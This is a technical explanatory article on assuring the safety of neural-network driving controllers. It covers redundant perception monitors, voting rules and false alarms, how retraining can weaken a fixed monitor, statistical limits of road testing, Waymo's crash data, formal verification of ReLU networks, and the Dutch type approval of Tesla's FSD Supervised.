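In the other two failures, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor had no rule against this. Yang and Wang suggest adding one, but their rule depends on whether the object really is a pedestrian. That information is available in the simulator, but a real car would need a second way to get it. A monitor that uses only the detector's output also can't identify a person the detector has never reported.

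BMW's Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away, has a monitor with its own perception. Werling and colleagues explain the principle with a simplified example in which another vehicle partly blocks the lane. A "comfort channel" does the normal driving, while three other channels, using radar, camera and lidar (a laser scanner), each check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. The car brakes if at least two of the three request emergency braking and the comfort channel hasn't responded well enough, so the comfort channel has no safety-critical role.

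This design comes close to putting a QM driving model behind a safety-rated monitor at Level 3, but much of the difficulty is now in the monitor, where each of the three channels uses a neural network to track objects. In BMW's example, engineers train the networks on separate datasets, following ISO/PAS 8800, to make simultaneous mistakes less likely.

Werling and colleagues also couldn't use decomposition to lower the channels' ASIL. No channel can detect a blocking vehicle every time, so none satisfies the original requirement by itself. All three kept the original ASIL B, even though a fault in one would not affect the car's response. Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard could allow a combined numerical analysis of software faults and perception errors. That seems reasonable, since the present rule doesn't account for how much the vote reduces the risk.

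A Level 3 monitor also has to respond to the errors it finds. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that a function becomes safe when it is switched off, but an automated vehicle has to keep driving until it reaches a safe state. BMW's real system therefore switches to a safe fallback path, and the car must still be able to perceive, steer and brake to follow it.

### False alarms

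A monitor that brakes whenever its detections are uncertain will catch more dangers, but it will also brake for shadows and bridges. Unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash, and drivers may turn off a system that does it often.

The choice of voting rule shows the trade-off. Suppose each of three channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a real obstacle and the same chance of reporting one on an empty road. If their errors are independent, the results are:

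| Car brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Misses a real obstacle | Brakes on an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| At least one channel | 1 in 1 billion | About 3 in 1,000 |
| At least two channels | About 3 in 1 million | About 3 in 1 million |
| All three channels | About 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Requiring two reports is a good compromise, because one faulty channel can neither trigger the brakes nor prevent braking.

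Engineers can also make a channel wait until it has detected an obstacle in several frames, but at 60 km/h the car travels 5 metres during a 0.3-second delay. In Werling and colleagues' example, this kind of filtering was the main reason for late braking. Removing it would have caused more false alarms, so the engineers instead limited how much faster the car could go than traffic in the next lane. This gave the car more time to respond when a vehicle pulled out.

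Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, or about one in 28. A carmaker would need to test such a monitor far more before letting it apply the brakes.

### Two failures in the same fog

The case for a monitor often rests on multiplying two small probabilities. Suppose a network fails to respond in 1 of every 10,000 encounters with an obstacle, and the monitor misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen in

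1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

or one encounter in 10 million.

Testing redundant sensors individually can save a lot of testing. Werling and colleagues imagine testing three sensors in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Assuming the sensors fail independently, they estimate that a two-out-of-three vote would fail about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing only the combined system, they would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

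The calculation is wrong if the same conditions cause both failures. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the network has failed)

Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog. The monitor misses 1 obstacle in 10 in fog and practically none in clear weather, so its overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that all of the network's failures happen in fog too:

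1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

In 10 million encounters, the car would have 100 double failures instead of one, although each component's average failure rate is unchanged. If only half of the network's failures happened in fog, the car would still have about 50 double failures.

Using different sensors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Rain can also shorten the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and make the road slippery, so the car starts braking later when it needs more room to stop. A carmaker therefore has to measure how often the monitor works in the situations where the network fails.

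### How further training can weaken a monitor

Those situations change whenever engineers retrain the network. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested how well an unchanged monitor works after retraining in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), a paper for the SAFECOMP computer-safety conference.

The researchers trained an end-to-end network to drive in a simulated city and saved five versions from different stages of training. The monitor was a conventional program that detected obstacles with lidar and applied the emergency brakes. Each version drove 2,400 trips with varying routes and traffic, and each trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed every trip with the monitor running and counted how many of the crashes it prevented.

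The results for the second and fifth versions show the problem:

| Traffic | Network version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

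In the heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less than the second without the monitor, but 18% more with the monitor. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent.

If we assume that the monitor works as well with the fifth version as it did with the second, we would predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all four traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

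The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the network, and the fifth version with the monitor was safer than the first version with it, so the experiment doesn't show that better networks generally make cars less safe. The simulated car was extremely immature, since even the best network crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in normal traffic without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues say that their numbers don't apply to real vehicles and present the result as proof that the effect can happen. There seems to be no published replication, so nobody knows how common the effect is in mature systems.

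The test also favored the monitor because the researchers enabled its brakes only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, so a false alarm could never cause a crash. They measured false alarms separately and found them in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation steps that needed no alarm. At ten steps a second, that averages one false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds, which would make a real car undriveable if each one triggered the brakes.

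Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers should test the network and monitor together after every change to the network. Repeating these tests is expensive for a company that retrains often, but the recommendation follows from the results, and ISO/PAS 8800 already requires new approval for a modified AI system.

A simple cap on steering torque avoids part of this problem, because the same 3 newton-metre limit applies to every version of the network. But the driver still has to catch the errors that the cap lets through, and may watch less closely as those errors become rarer.

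## What road testing and mathematical proof can show about a learned controller

Nobody can check a driving network by reading its rules, so developers need other evidence of how it behaves. They can let it drive and count the crashes, or prove mathematically that its output stays within a limit. Each method works well for some questions and fails for others.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a car has driven *n* kilometres without a fatal crash. The "proven in use" calculation from ISO 26262 works here too, but statisticians usually ask for 95% confidence instead of 70%. Assuming that fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per kilometre, they rule out any *r* that would put the chance of such a clean record, e^(−*rn*), below 5%:

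e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

After a million kilometres without a fatal crash, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about three per million kilometres.

The result means that a car with a rate worse than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record, not that this car has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to American roads. With human drivers, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the required test distance, about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

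Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions, and repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes:

| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | For reported injuries | For reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no such events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
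| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the second row is so high because an estimate that precise requires observing about 96 deaths. Safer cars take longer to measure because they have fewer of the events being counted. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't show before release, through test driving alone, that their cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

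### Why aviation's target is out of reach

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is much harder to test. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a similar case at NASA. They assumed a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which means one failure in about ten billion hours, and calculated how long engineers would wait on average to see it:

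| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to examine whether developers could save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

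In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same diminishing returns in a military command system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause the most frequent failures appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

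They also gave a rule for an observer with no other information. After a program has run for *t* hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of failing within the next *t* hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, which is far short of a billion.

The two papers show that engineers couldn't confirm such high reliability by testing, not that software this reliable can't exist. According to Daniels and Tudor, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the whole system so that no single program has to be that reliable. Engineers put a monitor behind a network for the same reason.

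Driving is an easier case because human drivers are much less safe than airliners. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours. That is roughly 270 times the aviation limit, so a large fleet can collect useful evidence within years.

### Adding evidence from before the road test

The 3/*n* rule leaves out everything the developer knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. An assessor first states how probable different failure rates seem, then updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But an assessor who has to state a probability for every possible rate will probably make up some of those probabilities, and with few or no crashes in the data, the made-up ones can determine the result.

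*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". The method then uses the set of probabilities that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit the statement.

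If the test has no deaths, the least favourable case is easy to describe. The car has a 90% chance of being exactly 100 times safer than a human, and a 10% chance of being very slightly worse than one. The odds that it is safe enough start at 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 19/9. A clean record of *n* miles multiplies them by e^((*p* − *g*)*n*), where *p* is the human death rate and *g* is the developer's goal, a hundredth of *p*:

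*n* = ln(19/9) / (*p* − *g*) ≈ 0.75 / 0.0000000108 ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles. The method can also be much stricter than Kalra and Paddock's classical one when deaths occur. To show a fatality rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, the car would need about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the classical method.

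The saving depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying it with a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, or with the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for evidence from such a record. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous uses, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. No company has built eight learned drivers and shown that each was 100 times safer than a human, so for now the 90% would have to rest mainly on the safety subsystem.

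### What happens after retraining

All of these calculations assume that the car stays the same. A developer who retrains the network after 69 million clean miles has a new version with no miles at all. The old record is still relevant if the new version is probably no worse, and Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving it would need:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra miles without a death |
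|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed in total because the assessor assumes less about the new version. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the goal of being 100 times safer than a human, but assumes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

More driving with the old version eventually stops helping. If the old version's record is extraordinarily good, it appears so safe that the new one could be worse, and the record provides little information about how much worse. In the least favourable case, all of the remaining doubt is then about the new version.

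Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even an ordinary bug fix, if it is bad, can make a program worse by any amount. Retraining changes a learned controller far more than a typical fix changes a program, so justifying 99% confidence about rare fatal errors would take a lot of evidence from recorded drives and simulation.

A developer could avoid some of the problem if the safety subsystem, rather than the network, determined the fatality rate. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason to treat the rate as constant through small updates, but they call that assumption a first approximation. Retraining the network changes which errors reach the subsystem, as Terrosi and colleagues found with their emergency-braking monitor.

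Assessors also need to know what kind of failure each record describes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. In its example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong: two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", assessors could not tell the two kinds apart, and the paper shows that attempts to use such data cautiously can still produce dangerously optimistic claims. It is also difficult to determine whether an intervention was unnecessary. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

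The same paper describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release cars in stages. The company starts with a small fleet, which limits the harm while the evidence of safety is weak, and adds cars as the clean record grows. Staged release suits learned controllers better than one large test before release, though the company should presumably go back a stage or two after each major retraining.

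### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the largest published record of driverless operation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through the end of March, so the fleet now adds about 50 million miles every three months. The total has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

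Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. It takes the human figures from police reports and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
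| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo plots its own confidence intervals in charts. The intervals above come from a simpler calculation that uses Waymo's rounded totals and treats the human crash rate as exactly known. The last interval is wide because it depends on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

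The benefit varies a lot between types of crash. These are the crashes with a reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

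Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total. A car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind, which may explain the smaller reduction. Unexpected braking by the Waymo car could also cause such crashes, and the totals don't separate the two explanations.

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. By the 3/*n* rule, having no serious crashes over that distance shows only that the rate is below 0.35 per million miles. The human rate is 0.22, so the Atlanta result by itself is not strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes. In Los Angeles, the same rule gives a limit of 0.045 after 67 million miles. That is well below the human rate of 0.15 there, so the Los Angeles result is strong evidence.

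### Objections to the comparison

Waymo does the analysis itself, which is a reason for caution. But US rules require it to report its crashes to NHTSA, it publishes the data other researchers need to repeat the calculation, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods.

*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports an objection from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, that Waymo's mileage is a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. This is a weak objection to the injury figures, because their precision depends mainly on the number of injury crashes, and Waymo's cars have had about 180. It is a much better objection to any claim about deaths.

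Robotaxis often travel with nobody inside to hurt, but this can't explain most of the fall in Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo says that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The fall in airbag crashes is almost the same as the fall in injury crashes.

The adjustment for unreported crashes matters more. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police, and raises the human crash rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be large, at 74% instead of 82%.

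It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare Waymo's cars with. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars. Insurance data can account for the age of the cars. In a study of 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than those for recent models. But nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. Its record shows that its cars are safer than the present mix of drivers, but not that they are safer than careful drivers.

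The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo doesn't adjust the comparison for time of day. Its cars can contact remote staff for help in confusing situations, so the record reflects the performance of the whole service, not just the driving software.

The most important limitation for assessing a learned controller is that Waymo combines data from all of its software versions. Waymo correctly notes that smaller groups would give less precise results and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. But a new version could have a serious fault for weeks before the combined figures changed noticeably. Before releasing a new version, Waymo uses a separate safety case, not this record, to decide whether it is safe enough.

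### Deaths are still too rare

Human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles at the 2024 US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't report deaths as a separate category. Its cars have been in fatal crashes, so the failure-free formula doesn't apply. For example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, in January 2025, and one person died.

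The safer the cars are, the fewer miles it takes to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. If they cause only 20% fewer, Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles would be needed, which would take more than 50 years at the present pace. If they cause 80% fewer, about the same as the reduction in injuries, around 580 million miles would probably be enough, and Waymo could reach that by the end of 2027. By then, the record would cover many versions of the software.

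It seems reasonable to expect fewer deaths from a service with 95% fewer serious crashes, but that means inferring the rate of fatal crashes from the rate of serious ones. A rare software fault could cause deaths without causing many minor injuries first.

### A proof for a very small network

A mathematical proof needs no miles at all. Most networks of this kind use a step called a ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero. Here is a steering network with only two of them:

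*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, *x* − 0.5)

*u* = 3*a* − 4*b*

The input *x* is how far the car is to the right of the lane's centre, from −1 to 1 metre. The output *u* is how hard the network steers left, in newton-metres. We want to prove that *u* is never negative, because a negative value would steer the car further right.

A quick method is to work out the range of each part. Here *a* lies between 0 and 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 0.5, so *u* must lie between −2 and 3. This range includes negative numbers, so the method can't rule out a negative *u*. The range is too wide because the method allows *a* to be 0 while *b* is 0.5, a combination that no position of the car can produce.

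An exact method considers each ReLU as either "off" (giving zero) or "on". Within each combination, the network is a simple straight-line formula:

| *a* | *b* | Positions | Formula | Range of *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | *x* up to 0 | *u* = 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | *x* from 0 to 0.5 | *u* = 3*x* | 0 to 1.5 |
| On | On | *x* from 0.5 to 1 | *u* = 2 − *x* | 1 to 1.5 |
| Off | On | None | – | – |

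The table covers every possible position, and *u* is never negative. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs, which no number of tests could do.

If training had produced a weight of −7 instead of −4, tests at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 metres would give 0, 0.75, 1.5 and 0.5, and all four would pass. But when both ReLUs are on, the formula would be *u* = 3.5 − 4*x*, which is negative beyond 0.875 metres. The proof would fail and produce a counterexample, such as *x* = 1, where the network steers the wrong way.

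### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Each ReLU can be on or off, so 300 of them have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to list. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that a computer can often avoid checking most of them. Their program extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear equations and inequalities. It splits the problem into separate on and off cases for a ReLU only when it has to. It also finds that many ReLUs are always on or always off for the inputs in question.

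The test used an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original system looks up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers had trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

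Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | Proved for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked | 8 hours |
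| If the other aircraft is close and coming from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Proved for the network checked | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is "clear of conflict" or another weak left | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample is as useful as the proofs because engineers can examine the exact situation in which the property fails. But proving these properties does not prove that two aircraft will never collide. Whether they collide depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft and their pilots respond to each one.

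### Progress since Reluplex

Verification tools have become much faster. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has used the ACAS Xu networks as a standard test, and the best tools now solve nearly all of those problems within about two minutes each. A program called α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It calculates limits on the network's output while tracking how the neurons depend on each other, which the quick method above does not do. If the limits are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and calculates new limits for each, using graphics processors to handle many cases at once.

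Researchers have also moved from single decisions to a controller's behaviour over time. They often use a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero when the system is at its target and positive everywhere else. If the controller makes the function fall at every step, the system must eventually settle at the target. For a car following a path, the function could combine the car's distance from the path and its error in direction.

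Engineers can train one network to control the system and another to serve as the Lyapunov function, then use a verifier to prove that the function's value falls everywhere within some region. Haoyu Li and colleagues improved both the training and the verification in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025). They proved stability over much larger regions than earlier methods had allowed, and their verification ran up to 10,000 times faster than an older type of solver.

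These guarantees hold for learned controllers, including ones that no person could check by reading the weights. But the examples are systems such as pendulums and simplified drones, whose movement researchers can describe with a few equations, and the controller usually receives only a few numbers, such as position and speed. A driving network has to work from camera images of busy streets, and no known equations describe how the people in them will move.

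### What nobody can write down

A verifier can check a property only if it is stated mathematically. A torque limit is easy to state that way, but "the network never misses a pedestrian" isn't. Nobody has a formula for telling whether an image contains a pedestrian, which is why engineers use a network.

Researchers usually prove something more limited, called local robustness. They take one photograph in which the network detects a pedestrian and prove that it would still do so if every pixel became very slightly lighter or darker. This rules out some strange errors. But if the pedestrian takes one step, many pixels change by far more than the proof allows. Even proving this for a million photographs would cover only images that are nearly identical to one of them.

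Another approach is to describe the images indirectly, as Sydney Katz and colleagues did in 2021 for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They trained a second network to produce camera images from the aircraft's position and direction, then verified the two networks together. This let them check whether the aircraft would stay on the taxiway, which is much more useful than checking local robustness. The proof holds only for images that the second network can produce, so it may not cover an unusual shadow or a puddle, and city streets vary far more than a taxiway does.

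Littlewood and Strigini identified two general weaknesses of proofs long before these tools existed. The proof itself can contain a mistake, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the product, not to the real product. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard demonstrated a version of the second weakness in 2021. Computers round numbers slightly, and the verifier they studied didn't account for this. They constructed images that fooled a network even though the verifier had declared it robust for them. Better tools can handle rounding, but they can't check whether engineers have chosen the right property to prove.

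### Choosing between the two kinds of evidence

Road records and proofs have almost opposite strengths:

| | Road record | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Situations the cars met | Every input in a stated range |
| Definition of safe behaviour | Not needed, because people can count injuries | Needed in mathematical form |
| When it is available | After millions of miles | Before the car drives at all |
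| After retraining | The new version needs new miles | A computer can repeat the proof |
| Main weakness | The software or the roads may change | The formal description may leave something out |

A road record can reveal dangers that nobody thought of. If a network brakes badly for people in unusual costumes, the crashes will eventually appear in the figures, even if no engineer wrote a requirement about costumes. A proof can't do this, but it can reveal a rare error that a fleet might not encounter for years, as with the steering network that failed only beyond 0.875 metres.

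Proofs are also much more practical than road testing when a controller is updated often. A company that retrains every month could rerun a proof about the controller's steering limits each time, perhaps overnight. Even Waymo's fleet would need about five weeks to drive the 19 million miles that Zhao and colleagues require in their 99% case.

Conservative Bayesian inference can combine road testing with mathematical proof, because a proof about a safety subsystem can raise the assessor's confidence before the road test. In Zhao and colleagues' example, raising that confidence from 10% to 90% reduces the road testing needed by about 400 million miles. But the proof has to concern the errors that kill people. If most of the remaining deaths would come from pedestrians the network fails to detect, a proof that it never steers too hard gives the assessor almost no reason to be more confident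 before the test.

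## How regulators approve learned control software

When a European authority considers a car or a driving system for type approval, it decides whether the whole product meets the legal requirements and is safe enough for the road. The manufacturer's hazard analysis may be part of the evidence, but the authority doesn't have to decide whether the network inside is QM or safety-rated.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's driving system

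On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system can steer, brake and accelerate in cities and on motorways. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over, so legally the system is driver assistance. If sensors show that the driver isn't paying attention, the car gives warnings, and after repeated lapses the driver temporarily can't switch the system on.

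RDW started from UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. According to Electrek (2026), the rules require measures against overreliance, including visual, audible and physical warnings. Tesla also has to report safety-critical incidents.

Parts of the system didn't fit the existing rules. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law lets an authority exempt a new technology if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as the rules require. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, describes three ways in which FSD Supervised departs from them:

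- The driver can take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads, whereas existing rules allow this only on motorways.
- The car can match the speed of other traffic when it is unsure of the speed limit.
- The system works as a single end-to-end whole, while some of the rules assume separate functions.

The third exemption addresses a legal version of the problem that Salay and colleagues found in ISO 26262, where an assessor expects components that an end-to-end network may not have. RDW could deal with the legal problem by granting an exemption, without deciding how to develop such a network to a particular ASIL.

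RDW's public explanations don't give an ASIL for the network or describe it as QM. Regulation 171 includes an audit of the manufacturer's safety concept, which covers both malfunctions and inadequate design, so Tesla may well have assigned safety levels inside the system. But knowing that the system has type approval isn't enough to work out what those levels are.

### The evidence RDW used

RDW assessed the system for more than 18 months. It says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, that it carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Testing took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including on busy city streets and in extreme weather.

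RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that test cars had driven in Europe with the system. It compared these cars with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but didn't have FSD Supervised. RDW's data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed its statistical analysis.

This is much more than a paperwork check, but RDW hasn't published the results, so readers can't tell which measurements it compared, how large the differences were or how often the test drivers had to intervene. RDW says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval, which limits what it can release.

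The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, asked RDW to publish evidence of benefits beyond those of crash-avoidance systems that are already compulsory, such as automatic emergency braking. ETSC also asked how the car judges that a driver's hands are "available" to take the wheel. RDW's comparison partly answers the first request because the comparison cars, recent Teslas that meet European rules, already have the compulsory systems, but the numbers are still missing.

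A separate dispute concerns statistics that Tesla publishes about itself. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, describes a Reuters investigation that found Tesla had given these figures to RDW and Swedish regulators. Independent researchers called the figures misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. According to ANP's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026), he accepted that people could doubt Tesla's claim but said it hadn't been part of RDW's assessment.

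Tesla could have supplied the statistics without RDW relying on them, so the two accounts are compatible. If RDW did ignore them, the researchers' criticism doesn't undermine the approval. Outsiders can't check whether it did, which is a good reason for RDW to publish at least a summary of the data it used.

RDW also changed its description of the result without explaining why. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June it called it "at least as safe". Both times it cited the strict monitoring of the driver as the reason. The June wording is closer to the legal test, which requires only equivalent safety.

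### What 24 million kilometres without "relevant incidents" shows

By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands, and RDW reported no "relevant incidents". The 3/*n* rule from the discussion of road testing gives an upper limit of about one such incident per 8 million kilometres, with 95% confidence.

That limit is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as "relevant". Reuters' *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* (2026) replaced the word with "serious", which RDW's explanation doesn't use. "Relevant" evidently excludes some collisions, because Tesla reported three over roughly the same period. EVwire reports that those three occurred over 7.0 million kilometres. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Safety Data from Netherlands* (2026), from a company that sells Tesla accessories, reports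 no motorway collisions in 16.6 million kilometres. The two distances add up to 23.6 million kilometres, so the three collisions presumably happened on other roads.

Tesla says its cars had 3.5 times fewer collisions with the system than when people drove them manually. On that basis, manual driving would have produced about 10 or 11 collisions instead of three. With so few collisions, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 17 times fewer, even if we treat the manual rate as exactly known.

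The same figures suggest that the data from before the approval could show little about collisions. If the test cars used a similar mix of roads, manual driving would have led to about one collision in 1.8 million kilometres, so a system no better could easily have had none. RDW may have compared more frequent events, such as hard braking, which would give more precise results but measure safety less directly.

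Deaths are even rarer. At the US rate, human drivers would cause roughly 0.2 deaths in 24 million kilometres, so we would expect almost any system to record no deaths over that distance.

All these figures also describe the driver and the system together. If the network made a dangerous mistake every 500 kilometres and the driver corrected every one, there would be 48,000 mistakes in 24 million kilometres and no collisions. Assessing the network would require knowing how often drivers took over and what would have happened if they hadn't.

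RDW requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones, but little of their content is public. On 1 December 2026, NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reported that there had still been no relevant incidents requiring RDW to intervene. This is a weaker statement than the one in June, since incidents could have happened without requiring intervention. NodoZone notes that the update gave neither the distance driven nor the number of driver takeovers, so we can't calculate a new limit from it.

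### The driver as the main safeguard

Jukka Juhola, a specialist at Traficom, calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's "primary means of risk management". RDW evidently agrees, since it bases its safety claim on how strictly the car monitors the driver. Like many low ASILs, the approval therefore depends on the assumption that an attentive person can correct the machine in time.

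Traficom has examined this assumption more critically than RDW has in public. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to find it before steering. The wheel may already be turning, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped one that is harder to grip. If this takes an extra half second, a car at 100 km/h travels another 14 metres. Tesla warns in its manual that the car may make sudden, unexpected manoeuvres, so the driver may have to act before any alert.

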